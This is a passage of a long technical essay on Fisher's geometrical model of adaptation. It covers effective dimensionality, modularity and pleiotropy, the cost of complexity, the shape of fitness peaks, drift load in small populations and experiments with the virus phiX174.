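When selection on the two traits is unequal, the chance that a mutation helps depends on which trait is wrong. If an animal's size is off by 1 and its coat is perfect, 49 per cent of random mutations of magnitude 0.5 help. If its size is perfect and its coat is off by 3, its fitness is the same, but only 31 per cent help. With equal selection on both traits, and either one off by 1, 42 per cent help. The percentages differ because an animal of the wrong size is on the flat side of the ellipse, where a sideways step changes only its coat and reduces fitness only slightly, whereas an animal with the wrong coat is at the pointed end, where a sideways step changes its size and reduces fitness more.

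Waxman and Welch describe this dependence on the starting point with a single quantity, calculated for the organism before it adapts. They find that unequal selection can shift adaptation towards either larger or smaller mutations, probably because an organism on the flat side of the ellipse can tolerate larger steps than one at the pointed end.

Martin and Lenormand (2006), in *A General Multivariate Extension of Fisher's Geometrical Model*, allow mutation to be unequal as well, with any pattern of correlations between traits. The mathematics remains manageable because one can choose new axes, each a combination of the original traits, along which mutation and selection both act independently. Each axis then needs only one number,

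λᵢ = aᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is the variance of mutational effects along the axis. An axis has a small λ if selection on it is weak or if mutations barely move it. In the language of matrices, the λs are the eigenvalues of the product of two matrices, one for selection and one for mutation.

### Effective dimensionality

At the optimum, a mutation lowers log-fitness by ½Σλᵢyᵢ², where the yᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The average cost is ½Σλ and its variance is ½Σλ². If the organism instead had k traits with the same λ, these would be kλ/2 and kλ²/2. Choosing k so that both the mean and the variance match those of the real organism gives the effective dimensionality,

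nₑ = (Σλ)²/Σλ².

In *Dynamique de l'adaptation*, Martin (2005) writes the same quantity as n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the λs divided by their mean. This quantity equals n when all the λs are equal and approaches 1 when one of them is much larger than the rest.

Suppose an organism has 100 traits and the i-th λ is 1/i, so the second axis matters half as much as the first and the hundredth a hundredth as much. The λs add up to 5.19 and their squares to 1.63, so nₑ is about 16. If the i-th λ is instead 1/i², the first axis accounts for 61 per cent of the total, and nₑ is about 2.5. Adding another 100 traits in the same pattern raises nₑ from 16 to 21 in the first case and leaves it at about 2.5 in the second. An organism can therefore gain many traits without becoming much more complex in the sense that determines the cost.

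*Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* treats all traits as equal on the grounds that the distribution of selection coefficients depends only on the sum of the λs. The sum determines the average effect of a mutation but not the variance. With 100 λs and the same sum, the variance at the optimum is six times as large when the λs are proportional to 1/i as when they are all equal.

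The effect on the speed of adaptation can be large. With z = 1 and r = 0.1, the expected gain in log-fitness per mutation is 0.000042 for 100 equal traits and about 0.00043, ten times as much, for 16. Martin and Lenormand conclude that complexity may have a cost, but a much weaker one than earlier theory suggested.

### What a single number leaves out

Matching the mean and variance does not match the rest of the distribution. When the λs follow 1/i, the fitness losses from mutations at the optimum have a skewness of 1.6, compared with 0.7 for the matched organism with 16 equal traits. The organism with unequal traits has more mutations that are far worse than average, because some happen to make a large change along the most important axis.

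The match is also poor for mutations that do almost no harm. When the λs follow 1/i², only about 1 per cent of mutations at the optimum do less than 15 per cent of the average harm, but the matched distribution gives 10 per cent. A mutation is nearly harmless only if it makes little difference to fitness on every axis, including the many minor ones that count for little in nₑ. This matters at the end of an adaptive walk, when a mutation has to bring the phenotype very close to the optimum to help. Sufficiently near the optimum, the share of mutations that help is proportional to s₀^(n/2), where s₀ is the log-fitness deficit and n is the full number of traits, not the effective number.

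Farther from the optimum, the main loss is the direction of the displacement. Suppose that the whole deficit lies on one axis, with λ = λₖ. For small mutations, the part of s that comes from movement along this axis has a standard deviation of √(2s₀λₖ). The sideways movements cost ½Σλ on average, so the scaled mutation size becomes roughly

x = Σλ / (2√(2s₀λₖ)).

With equal traits this reduces to r√n/(2z). With unequal traits, two organisms of the same fitness can have very different values of x.

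All the organisms in the table have a fitness of 0.61, and their mutations lower log-fitness by 0.005 on average. In the last two rows, the λs are proportional to 1/i, and the calculation also allows for variation in how harmful mutations are.

| Organism | Chance of helping | Expected gain in log-fitness per mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 equal traits | 0.31 | 0.000042 |
| 16 equal traits | 0.42 | 0.00043 |
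| 100 unequal traits, displaced along the strongest axis | 0.46 | 0.0015 |
| 100 unequal traits, displaced along the weakest axis | 0.14 | 0.0000027 |

An organism displaced along its strongest axis adapts more than 500 times as fast as one displaced along its weakest, although both have an effective dimensionality of 16. The organism displaced along its weakest axis adapts even more slowly than the one with 100 equal traits. Progress along the weak axis brings little benefit, while every mutation can still disturb the axes that matter more.

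Martin and Lenormand leave the direction of displacement out of their approximation because it may be impossible to measure, and they find that it makes fairly little difference. Their simulations drew the displacement at random across all the traits, so the whole deficit rarely fell on one minor axis. Even so, the approximation somewhat overestimated the proportion of helpful mutations away from the optimum.

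Selection itself tends to produce the unfavourable case. While mutations are small, the displacement on each axis shrinks at a rate proportional to its λ, so in the example it shrinks a hundred times as fast on the strongest axis as on the weakest. After a while, most of the remaining deficit lies on weak axes. Effective dimensionality therefore describes the start of an adaptive walk better than its later stages, when it makes adaptation look too easy.

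Other extensions of the model also keep this dependence on the starting point. *Fisher's geometrical model of evolutionary adaptation* allows mutations to be both correlated and biased in one direction, and finds that the distribution of selection coefficients depends on the parent's traits as well as on mutation and selection. *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* uses an effective number of traits to relate a gene variant's effect on one trait to the strength of selection against the variant. This approximation works in most cases, but it fails in an extreme case that no effective number can describe.

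### Correlated traits and large networks

The 1/i pattern is only an illustration, and nobody can list all the λs of a real organism. Martin and Lenormand therefore asked what to expect if the correlations between traits were random, with positive and negative values equally likely. Let ρ₁ be the typical size of the correlations in selection and ρ₂ that of the correlations in mutation. For a large number of traits,

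nₑ ≈ n / (1 + n(ρ₁² + ρ₂²)).

With 40 traits, nₑ is about 22 if both kinds of correlation are typically 0.1, and about 3 if both are 0.38. As n grows, nₑ levels off at 1/(ρ₁² + ρ₂²), which is 50 for correlations of 0.1. Going from 100 to 1,000 traits at that correlation raises nₑ only from 33 to 48, so the extra 900 traits add little to the cost of complexity.

This levelling-off depends on the correlations staying equally strong as traits are added, so it would not happen if new traits were largely independent of the old ones. The formula also has the same weaknesses as nₑ, so an organism with 1,000 traits could still be very slow to correct an error on a minor axis.

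Random correlations can also produce Fisher's spheres. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, let fitness depend only on the distance to the optimum, and justify this with an argument that Guillaume Martin made in 2014. Martin started from a large network of underlying traits, such as the activities of enzymes, which determine a much smaller number of traits under selection. Each mutation disturbs many parts of the network, so its effect on any one selected trait is the sum of many small contributions. Such sums are approximately normally distributed, whatever the distribution of the individual contributions. If the connections are numerous and random, no selected trait receives much more variation than another, and the λs are nearly equal.

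The random-matrix results in Martin's thesis indicate how large the network has to be. If p independent underlying factors produce n selected traits through random connections, and selection acts equally on all the traits, the squared CV of the λs is about n/p. With 1,000 factors and 10 selected traits, the λs all lie roughly between 0.8 and 1.2 times their average, and nₑ is 9.9. With 100 factors and 1,000 selected traits, nₑ is only 91, because mutations can move the traits in no more than 100 independent ways. The model can therefore produce nearly equal traits or a ceiling on complexity, depending on whether the factors outnumber the traits.

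Martin's 2014 argument requires that mutations affect many underlying traits, that these traits greatly outnumber those under selection, and that the population be close enough to an optimum for the network to respond almost linearly. Under the same conditions, the network can also produce one dominant direction, with all the others alike. The argument makes isotropy less arbitrary than it looks in Fisher's version. But it doesn't justify isotropy far from the optimum, where a population would be after a drastic change in its environment, or in a network made of nearly separate parts.

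### Other ways for fitness to fall with distance

So far, log-fitness has fallen with the square of the distance to the optimum. This is a reasonable approximation near the top of almost any smooth peak, but it may be wrong farther away. Tenaillon considers the more general curve

w = exp(−αz^Q),

where α sets the overall strength of selection and Q the shape of the peak. The usual bell-shaped curve has α = ½ and Q = 2. With Q = 1 the peak comes to a sharp point, and with Q = 4 it has a broad, nearly flat top and steep sides.

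The chance that a mutation helps depends only on geometry, not on α or Q, so Fisher's curve is unchanged.

The benefit of a helpful mutation does change. For a small step, s is the reduction in distance multiplied by the local slope of log-fitness, which gives

s ≈ αQz^(Q−1) × (r/√n)(y − x).

The slope is the same for every mutation at a given distance, and it doesn't involve n. Repeating the derivation of the rate of adaptation gives an expected gain per mutation of

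2α²Q²z^(2Q−2) × (r²/n)M(x).

The rate of adaptation still falls as 1/n for mutations of a fixed, very small size, and as 1/n² for mutations of the best size, which is still x ≈ 0.925. The powers of n in the cost of complexity therefore do not depend on the fitness curve being bell-shaped. They do require selection coefficients to be small and fitness to depend only on distance from the optimum. The second condition fails if the worst trait alone determines fitness.

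Q strongly affects how adaptation slows over time. Each time the distance to the optimum halves, the rate of adaptation from very small mutations stays the same if Q = 1, falls to a quarter if Q = 2, and falls to 1/64 if Q = 4. A slowdown in an evolving population's gains could thus reflect the shape of the peak as well as the number of traits.

Q also determines how harmful mutations combine. With many traits, two random mutations of equal size are nearly at right angles, so together they take an organism √2 times as far from its optimum as either alone. Together they do 2^(Q/2) times the harm of one, or 1.4 times for Q = 1, twice for Q = 2 and four times for Q = 4. The harms add up on average only when Q = 2. Tenaillon reports experiments on viruses, bacteria and yeast in which some pairs of mutations were more harmful than the sum of their separate effects and others less. The model predicts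 such a spread even when Q = 2, because individual pairs are not exactly at right angles.

### Several peaks from one optimum

With a limited set of mutations, side effects can produce several fitness peaks in a smooth trait space, just as overshooting the optimum can. For example, an organism at z = 1 might have two possible mutations that each move it 0.06 towards the optimum and 0.3 sideways, in the same sideways direction. Either one alone reduces its distance to the optimum to 0.987, but both together increase it to 1.065. Each mutation is therefore harmful once the other is present, a reversal known as sign epistasis.

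*Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* simulated how often sign epistasis occurs between helpful mutations that fixed in separate populations. With 100 traits and a starting fitness of 0.95, it occurred in up to 20 per cent of pairs, mostly because of side effects. When the starting fitness was only 0.1, more than 95 per cent of the landscapes built from five mutations had none. Experiments show the same tendency. A landscape from a poorly adapted bacterial strain, which gained 100 per cent in fitness over 600 generations, was smoother than one from a better-adapted strain, which gained only 30 per cent over 2,000 generations. But two landscapes are limited evidence, and models without traits can also produce landscapes of this kind.

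With more mutations, the number of peaks can be very large. Suppose only one trait matters, the organism is at z = 1, and ten available mutations each move it 0.2 towards the optimum. Any five of them put it at the optimum, and adding or removing one makes it worse. There are 252 ways to choose five mutations out of ten, so 252 of the 1,024 genotypes are peaks. These peaks are equally high because the mutations are identical. If the mutations differ in size, most combinations miss the optimum by different amounts, and some peaks are lower than others.

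Hwang and colleagues show that the average number of peaks grows exponentially with the number of available mutations, even with a single trait. Most of their results hold whatever the shape of the fitness curve, because a peak depends only on which genotypes are fitter than their neighbours. But the mutations must be able to reach the optimum. About half of them point towards it, and each of these moves the organism by an average of 0.8 standard deviations of the mutational effect on one trait. Ten mutations can thus easily reach an optimum less than about four standard deviations away.

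Adding traits can make these landscapes more or less rugged, depending on the other parameters. Hwang and colleagues therefore warn that calling the number of traits "complexity" can be misleading. Even an organism with one trait can have a landscape with many peaks. Orr derived the cost of complexity for a trait space with a single peak.

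## Mutations that affect only some traits

Unequal traits can weaken the cost of complexity, but the calculations so far still assume that every mutation can affect every trait. Real mutations may affect fewer. *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy* (Zhang, 2023) cites a survey of 70 mouse skeletal traits that found 120 genomic regions with detectable effects on them. The median region affected six traits.

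Some of the missing effects may be too small to detect. *On the pleiotropic structure of the genotype-phenotype map and the evolvability* (2012) analyses models in which every gene affects every trait by varying amounts, and shows that they can produce data similar to those from real experiments. Counts of measured features can also miss differences that matter to selection. In *The many faces of pleiotropy*, Paaby and Rockman (2013) give the example of a mutation that changes an animal's metabolic rate, which affects its reproduction differently early and late in life. A biologist would count metabolic rate as one altered trait, even though selection acts on both early and late reproduction.

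Nobody has settled how common such selective mutations are. It is easier to work out what they would do to the cost of complexity.

### Splitting the traits into modules

An organism might benefit if its traits fell into groups, or modules, and each mutation affected only one module. A mutation could then improve its teeth without harming its fur. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) opens with a parable, published by Herbert Simon in 1962, that illustrates a similar benefit. Two watchmakers build watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. One watchmaker's unfinished watch falls apart at every call. The other builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, loses little work each time and prospers.

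Welch and Waxman (2003), in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, tested whether modularity would remove the cost that Orr had found. They concluded that modules and other changes to the model reduce the cost to a limited extent, but that Orr's finding is robust.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose that n traits form k modules of equal size, and that each mutation has size r as before but changes only the traits in one randomly chosen module. If all the modules are equally far from their optima, each has n/k traits and lies at a distance of z/√k from its own optimum. The scaled mutation size within a module is then

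r√(n/k) / (2z/√k) = r√n/(2z) = x.

The number of modules cancels out, including from the selection coefficient s, so the rate of adaptation stays the same. Each mutation has fewer side effects, but it can also correct less error, because it affects only its own module.

Now suppose that only one module is maladapted, so the whole distance z lies within it. This module behaves like an organism with n/k traits, and its scaled mutation size is only x/√k. By Orr's formula, each mutation in it brings an expected gain of (2r²z²k/n)M(x/√k). But only one mutation in k affects this module, and the rest can only do harm elsewhere. The expected gain per mutation is therefore

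(2r²z²/n) × M(x/√k).

The rate of adaptation still includes the factor 1/n. Modules can only raise M, which never exceeds ½. For an organism with 100 traits at z = 1 and mutations of size 0.1, ten modules make adaptation 1.8 times as fast as it would be without modules, and no number of modules could make it more than 2.4 times as fast.

Modules help much more when mutations are too large for a complex organism. With 1,000 traits and the same z and r, a hundred modules of ten traits make adaptation 21 times as fast. Going from 100 to 1,000 traits slows adaptation 113-fold without modules, but exactly tenfold with modules of ten. The tenfold slowdown matches a rate of adaptation proportional to 1/n, and Welch and Waxman found that the rate always falls at least this steeply as n grows. If mutations have the best size for the maladapted module, the rate falls as 1/n instead of 1/n², provided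 that added traits form new modules rather than enlarging existing ones.

### When modules slow adaptation down

Lorenz and colleagues report that Welch and Waxman also found that modules can slow adaptation. The calculation for equally maladapted modules does not show this because it uses the normal approximation, which requires many traits per module. With few traits per module, the most favorable mutation directions disappear. The table gives the speed of adaptation relative to an organism without modules, for 100 traits, z = 1 and r = 0.1.

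| Modules | Traits per module | All traits equally wrong | Only one module wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

In the bottom row, each mutation changes a single trait. If all 100 traits are equally far from their best values, each is off by 0.1, and half of all mutations help, up from 31 per cent without modules. But none raises fitness by more than 0.5 per cent. The rate of adaptation depends on the square of s, so losing the few very good mutations slows adaptation more than gaining many slightly good ones speeds it up. With mutations of size 0.2 or more, adaptation stops, because even a step in the right direction overshoots the trait's best value by at least as much as the original error. Without modules, 16 per cent of mutations of size 0.2 would still help.

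Luis-Miguel Chevin, Guillaume Martin and Thomas Lenormand reached a related result in 2010 with a model in which each gene affects its own limited set of trait combinations. This restricted pleiotropy could sharply reduce the overall proportion of helpful mutations. It also made separate populations more likely to adapt through the same gene, because only a few genes may be able to correct a given error.

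Most environmental changes probably fall between shifting the optimum for one module and shifting it equally for all of them. If the optimum moves in a random direction, modules make no difference on average to the speed of the first step. That speed depends on the angle between the mutation and the direction of the optimum, which has the same distribution whether the mutation is random and the optimum fixed or the other way round. Modules therefore speed up adaptation only if environmental changes tend to shift the optimum mainly for a few of them.

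Gutenkunst and Sethna (2007), in *Adaptive mutation of biochemical reaction constants*, study the extreme case in which each mutation changes a single trait. Their traits are the rates of an organism's biochemical reactions, which are about as numerous as its genes. They argue that most small mutations change only one or a few of these rates. When they average over starting points in all directions, they get the same distribution of fitness effects as with universal pleiotropy.

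For any particular starting point, though, the two cases differ. A mutation that changes one trait can at best remove that trait's share of the fitness deficit. With 100 traits and a random displacement, the worst trait typically accounts for about 7 per cent of the deficit in log-fitness, and with 10,000 traits for less than 0.2 per cent. Gutenkunst and Sethna predict that the most beneficial mutations all affect the same trait. Even with 10,000 traits, the best possible change to the worst trait is on average about 11 per cent more beneficial than the best possible change to any other, a difference they consider easy to measure.

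*Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* likewise suggests that most of its qualitative results should hold without universal pleiotropy, though the exact numbers may change.

### How mutation size changes with the number of traits

The module calculation keeps the size of mutations fixed as traits are added. Relaxing that assumption can change the answer far more than modules do. Suppose that a mutation affecting n traits has a total size of

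r = anᵇ,

where a and b are constants. The expected gain in log-fitness per mutation becomes

2a²z² × n^(2b−1) × M(x).

Orr's result corresponds to b = 0. Setting b = ½ gives the fixed size per trait that Orr rejected. The power of n then disappears, and only M(x) falls as n increases.

Many current models use b = ½. For example, in *Predicting the prevalence of genetic trade-offs among adaptive substitutions*, Connallon, Czuppon and colleagues (2025) draw a mutation's effect on each trait independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation m. The average mutation then lowers log-fitness by nm²/2, which increases with the number of traits, n. The typical benefit or harm from movement along the line to the optimum is mz, where z is the distance to the optimum, and does not depend on n. Adding traits therefore increases a mutation's harmful side effects without increasing its potential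 benefit.

If b is greater than ½, the power of n is positive, so the rate first rises with the number of traits, then falls once the decline in M(x) outweighs that increase. The next table compares the three cases, with the rate at ten traits set to 1. All three use z = 1, and with ten traits a mutation changes each trait by about 0.01.

| Number of traits | Total size fixed (b = 0) | Size per trait fixed (b = 0.5) | Size per trait rising (b = 0.6) |
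|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.084 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.0045 | below 0.0000001 | below 0.0000001 |

In 2010, Zhi Wang, Ben-Yang Liao and Jianzhi Zhang argued from this peak that the cost of complexity is much lower than Orr had found, and that an intermediate level of complexity may even speed up adaptation. They estimated b at about 0.6 from the shapes of yeast cells with single genes deleted. Paaby and Rockman dispute such data because small effects can escape detection and the yeast surveys left out 1,105 lethal deletions. In his later review, Zhang adds an estimate of 0.724 for the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. In the same study that produced this estimate, the strongest signs of positive selection were on gene variants with intermediate pleiotropy, as the argument predicts.

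The peak can be shallow. With b = 0.6 it comes at about 20 traits in the table, where adaptation is only 5 per cent faster than with ten. If all the mutations were a tenth as large, the peak would move to about 170 traits, and adaptation there would be nearly 50 per cent faster than with ten. Beyond the peak, the decline eventually becomes far steeper than in Orr's version, because mutations keep growing while the organism's tolerance for them shrinks. The initial rise comes from larger mutations rather than from complexity itself, and an organism with ten traits would benefit from larger mutations too.

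I also doubt that the estimates of b measure what matters for Orr's cost, which concerns species with different numbers of traits. The estimates compare genes within one species and show that genes affecting more traits change each of them more. A yeast gene that affects 50 traits may well have larger effects than one that affects five, but it doesn't follow that mutations are larger in mice than in yeast. Zhang considers a simpler comparison, in which a mutation affects the same proportion of traits in each species, and says that Orr's formula still predicts a cost, though a smaller one.

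The argument uses n for both the number of traits an organism has and the number that one mutation affects, which are equal under universal pleiotropy. In 2011, João Lourenço, Nicolas Galtier and Sylvain Glémin gave each number its own parameter and showed that methods for estimating complexity should be expected to disagree, because some respond to the total number of traits and others to the number a mutation affects. *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* goes further by assigning a complexity to each gene. With complexity defined this way, the spread of fitness effects across the genome fitted Fisher's model more closely than comparisons between whole species had.

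### Whether complex organisms have more mutations

Orr compared organisms with the same supply of mutations. A complex organism may have a larger supply, since extra traits probably need extra genes, and every gene can mutate. If the supply grew in proportion to the number of traits, it would cancel the factor 1/n. Adding modules of a fixed size would not slow adaptation when only one module is maladapted, because that module would receive the same number of mutations however many others the organism had.

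In 2006, Ralph Haygood examined whether the supply of mutations grows fast enough. He measured the complexity of multicellular organisms by their number of visibly distinct cell types. Genome size tended to increase with this number, despite much scatter, which suggested that complex organisms offer a larger target for mutation. But the number of mutations that a whole population produces in a given stretch of DNA tended to decrease with complexity. A major reason is that complex organisms usually have smaller populations. Zhang gives typical effective population sizes of about 100,000 for vertebrates, a million for invertebrates and land plants, and 100 million or more for free-living bacteria and other prokaryotes.

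Haygood concluded that the total supply of mutations probably increases with complexity, but probably not fast enough to eliminate the cost of complexity. The evidence is indirect. Genome size is a crude measure of the mutational target because much DNA has little or no effect on fitness, and the number of cell types is an equally crude measure of n.

### Networks that evolved their own complexity

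The models so far fix the number of traits and how many of them each mutation affects. In *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*, Hervé Le Nagard, Lin Chao and Olivier Tenaillon let both evolve. They used small artificial neural networks that turn one number into another through a series of nodes, each of which receives the outputs of all the earlier ones. The networks had 4, 6, 9, 14 or 19 nodes, and their genes were the strengths of the connections and one adjustable value per node.

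Each network received 100 input values, and its 100 outputs had to trace a target curve. The targets were Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves that bend more often as their order increases, from one bend at order 2 to seven at order 8, the highest used. Fitness was exp(−5E), where E is the average squared error divided by the variance of the target. A network that always produced the target's average value would therefore have a fitness of 0.7 per cent.

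Each population contained 500 networks that reproduced asexually. In each generation, each network had a 1 per cent chance of a mutation, which shifted one of its values by a random amount. Between 30 and 80 populations evolved for each combination of network size and target, either for at least 10 million generations or until they reached a fitness of 0.99. Larger networks did better on the hardest target. At order 8, 82 per cent of the populations with 19 nodes passed a fitness of 15 per cent, compared with 29 per cent of those with four nodes.

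The 100 outputs do not all vary independently. If every mutation shifted all of them in the same proportions, the network could vary in only one way and would have a complexity of 1. To count the independent ways each network could vary, Le Nagard and colleagues recorded how 1,000 mutations changed its outputs and applied the formula for effective dimensionality. They measured pleiotropy with a similar formula, which gives 1 for a mutation that affects a single output and 100 for one that affects all outputs equally.

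Complexity depended more on the task than on the size of the network. The order of the target explained 40 per cent of the variation in complexity, and the number of nodes explained 20 per cent. On the easiest target, networks with 19 nodes were no more complex than those with four, although they had 15 times as many values that could mutate.

Complexity rose as pleiotropy fell. A typical mutation disturbed most of the outputs in the simplest networks, whereas different mutations affected different parts of the curve in the most complex ones. Evolution could therefore adjust one part without disrupting the rest, which made high fitness possible. Among networks with 19 nodes evolving towards the curve of order 4, only those with a complexity above 2.2 and an average pleiotropy below 45 reached a fitness above 40 per cent. When the researchers rejected every mutation that raised complexity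 above a set limit, the highest fitness reached depended strongly on that limit.

But complexity levelled off at a value that depended on the target, even when the researchers tried to force it up by making selection stricter every 100,000 generations, so that a population's fitness dropped back to 3 per cent. When they moved networks that had adapted to the curve of order 8 to the easier curve of order 4, the networks gradually lost complexity until they matched those that had evolved on the easier curve from the start. Le Nagard and colleagues attribute the loss to a cost of complexity, since drift makes it harder to keep many independent traits close to their best values.

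Selection for decoupled mutations was weak and indirect. A mutation's effect on complexity did not correlate with its effect on fitness. Even while average complexity was rising, almost as many fixed mutations lowered it as raised it. Having more independent traits gave a network no immediate advantage, but it let the network's descendants reach combinations of outputs that they otherwise could not.

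Restricted pleiotropy therefore plays a different role here than in Welch and Waxman's model, where modules divide up a fixed number of traits. In the networks, decoupling the effects of mutations creates the independent traits, so lower pleiotropy goes with a higher n. The benefit is a higher attainable fitness. Le Nagard and colleagues did not test whether the more complex networks adapted faster or slower, so their experiment doesn't measure the cost that Orr calculated.

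Most of the networks also became modular. In 1,296 of 1,368, the links between mutable values and outputs formed more distinct groups than chance would predict, although Le Nagard and colleagues warn that they do not fully understand the measure's statistical properties. By contrast, Lorenz and colleagues describe simulations by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon in which logic circuits and neural networks did not become modular under a fixed goal, and those that started out modular soon lost their modules. Modules appeared when the goal kept changing but each new goal shared parts with the last, and evolution also became faster. The two studies measured modularity differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Kashtan and Alon's changing goals resemble the case in which modules speed up adaptation in Fisher's model, because each change leaves some parts of the system well adapted and others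 poorly adapted.

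## How far from the optimum small populations settle

Orr's equation leaves out the harmful mutations that drift fixes, which keep a real population short of the optimum. Near the optimum, helpful mutations are rare and have tiny advantages, and drift fixes slightly harmful ones almost as readily. In a population of 1,000, a mutation with s = −0.0001 is 82 per cent as likely to fix as one with s = 0.0001. If harmful mutations of this size arise more than about 1.2 times as often as helpful ones, the population loses fitness. As it moves away from the optimum, helpful mutations become more common, until gains and losses balance. The drift load is the difference between the population's fitness at this balance and the fitness at the optimum.

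### Deriving the drift load

Suppose that genotype B has a log-fitness higher than that of genotype A by s, and that mutation turns A into B as often as it turns B into A. Over a long period, the population must switch from A to B as often as it switches back. If it spends a share P(A) of its time at A and P(B) at B, then P(A)π(s) = P(B)π(−s), where π is the probability of fixation. Putting in Kimura's formula for π gives

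P(B)/P(A) = exp((2N − 2)s) = (w(B)/w(A))^(2N−2).

The time a population spends at each genotype is therefore proportional to the genotype's fitness raised to the power 2N − 2. If B is 1 per cent fitter than A, a population of 10 spends 1.2 times as long at B as at A, a population of 100 spends 7 times as long, and a population of 1,000 almost never leaves B. *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (Sella and Hirsh, 2005) draws a precise analogy between this result and thermodynamics. Log-fitness corresponds to negative energy and population size to inverse temperature, so a small population often occupies low-fitness genotypes, just as molecules in a hot gas often occupy high-energy states.

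Fitness pulls the population inwards, but there is more room farther out. The volume of trait space at distance z from the optimum is proportional to zⁿ⁻¹, so with 100 traits there is about 6 × 10²⁹ times as much of it at 2z as at z. Tenaillon, Silander and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach*, combined the two effects. With the bell-shaped fitness curve, the probability of finding the population at distance z is proportional to

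zⁿ⁻¹ exp(−(N − 1)z²).

This is the distribution of distances that results if each trait's error independently follows a bell curve with variance 1/(2N − 2). The average of z² is then n/(2N − 2). Since the log-fitness deficit is z²/2, its average is n/(4N − 4), or about

n/(4N).

For the more general fitness curve w = exp(−αz^Q), the average deficit is about n/(2QN).

An organism with 1,000 traits therefore loses about 2.5 per cent of its maximum fitness in a population of 10,000, about 22 per cent in a population of 1,000 and 92 per cent in a population of 100. In the population of 1,000, each trait is typically off by only 0.022, which alone would reduce fitness by 0.025 per cent, but the losses from all 1,000 traits combine. In a population of 100,000, a typical size for vertebrates, the total loss is only 0.25 per cent.

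Complex organisms also settle within a narrow range of fitness. With 1,000 traits and N = 1,000, the log-fitness deficit averages 0.25, with a standard deviation of only 0.011. Such a population has almost no chance of being at the optimum, even though the optimum is the most likely combination of traits.

Substituting the typical equilibrium distance, √(n/(2N)), into Fisher's scaled mutation size gives

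x = r√(N/2),

which doesn't contain the number of traits. A complex organism settles farther out than a simple one, at the distance where a mutation of a given size is as likely to help as it is in the simple organism at its own equilibrium. For mutations of size 0.1, that chance is 24 per cent at N = 100 and 1.3 per cent at N = 1,000. At N = 10,000 it is less than one in a trillion, so a population of that size needs smaller mutations to get near its equilibrium at all.

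### What the load depends on

The derivation assumes only one thing about mutation, that a change and its reversal are equally frequent. The result therefore does not depend on the size of mutations or the number of traits each one affects. At equilibrium, the population makes every step as often in one direction as in the other, so half of the mutations that fix are helpful and half are harmful.

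Grouping the traits into modules also has no effect on drift load, because the total number of traits stays the same. The strength of selection on each trait has no effect either. If selection on one trait is a hundredth as strong as on the others, drift carries that trait ten times as far from its best value, and the resulting loss of fitness is again 1/(4N). The rate of adaptation, by contrast, can depend more on a few important traits than on many minor ones. The organism described earlier, with 100 unequal traits and an effective dimensionality of 16, therefore has the drift load of 100 traits.

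The mutation rate affects how long a population takes to reach equilibrium. When selection on individual mutations is weak compared with drift, the population covers most of the distance to equilibrium in roughly n/(uNr²) generations, where u is the mutation rate per individual. For 100 traits, N = 100, r = 0.1 and u = 0.001, this is about 100,000 generations. A trait under selection one hundredth as strong as usual takes a hundred times longer. A species whose environment changes every few thousand generations may therefore never reach the predicted load.

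The loss of fitness also depends on the shape of the fitness peak. With 1,000 traits and N = 10,000, the loss is 4.9 per cent for a sharp peak (Q = 1) and 1.2 per cent for a flat-topped one (Q = 4). Tenaillon explains that when Q is higher, each further harmful mutation reduces fitness more, so selection removes it more easily.

The formula also leaves out the mutation load, which is the fitness a population loses through new harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed. When Nu is much less than 1, this load is about u, and one can add it to the drift load. At N = 1,000 and u = 0.0001, it adds 0.0001 to the deficit of 0.25. For populations with Nu above 1, Tenaillon gives a mutation load of √(nus̄/2), where s̄ is the average harm done by a mutation, so the load again depends on the details of mutation. An asexual population large enough for drift to be negligible cannot lose more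 than about u through recurrent mutation, so this expression also requires u to exceed about ns̄/2. With 10 traits, s̄ = 0.01 and u = 0.2, the condition holds and the load is 0.1.

Two earlier models gave similar results. Hartl and Taubes (1998), in *Towards a theory of evolutionary adaptation*, let fitness fall with the square of the distance from the optimum and found an average equilibrium fitness of 1 − (n + 1)/(8N). When there are many traits, the load is about half that in the formula above, but it depends on n and N in the same way. Individual populations are scattered around the optimum, but their average position is exactly at it because they are equally likely to deviate in every direction. Hartl and Taubes connected the steady fixation of slightly harmful mutations to the nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution, which attributes much of the change in DNA sequences to mutations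 with very small effects on fitness.

Art Poon and Sarah Otto, in *Compensating for our load of mutations* (2000), assumed that fitness falls linearly, w = 1 − z, and estimated equilibrium fitness at about 2N/(2N + n). This gives a fitness loss of 4.8 per cent for n = 1,000 traits and N = 10,000. Tenaillon and colleagues confirmed the formula but objected to the assumption of linearity because it makes mutations implausibly harmful in unfit organisms. A mutation that reduces fitness by 10 per cent at the optimum halves it when fitness is 0.2 and is lethal when fitness is below 0.1.

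### Viruses at different population sizes

This kind of equilibrium is possible only if an unfit population has enough helpful mutations. Whitlock, Griswold and Peters (2003), in *Compensating for the meltdown*, note that populations with only harmful mutations eventually decline to extinction, because drift fixes a small fraction of those mutations. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, looked for a fitness level at which this decline stops in φX174, a virus that infects *E. coli*.

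Silander and colleagues controlled the size of virus populations by choosing how many plaques, the clear spots that viruses make on a layer of bacteria, to carry over at each transfer. They evolved three populations from a fit ancestor at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100). Four more populations, at sizes 3 and 10, started from unfit ancestors. The researchers treated the viruses with a mutagen throughout and measured fitness after 90 transfers, or about 450 generations.

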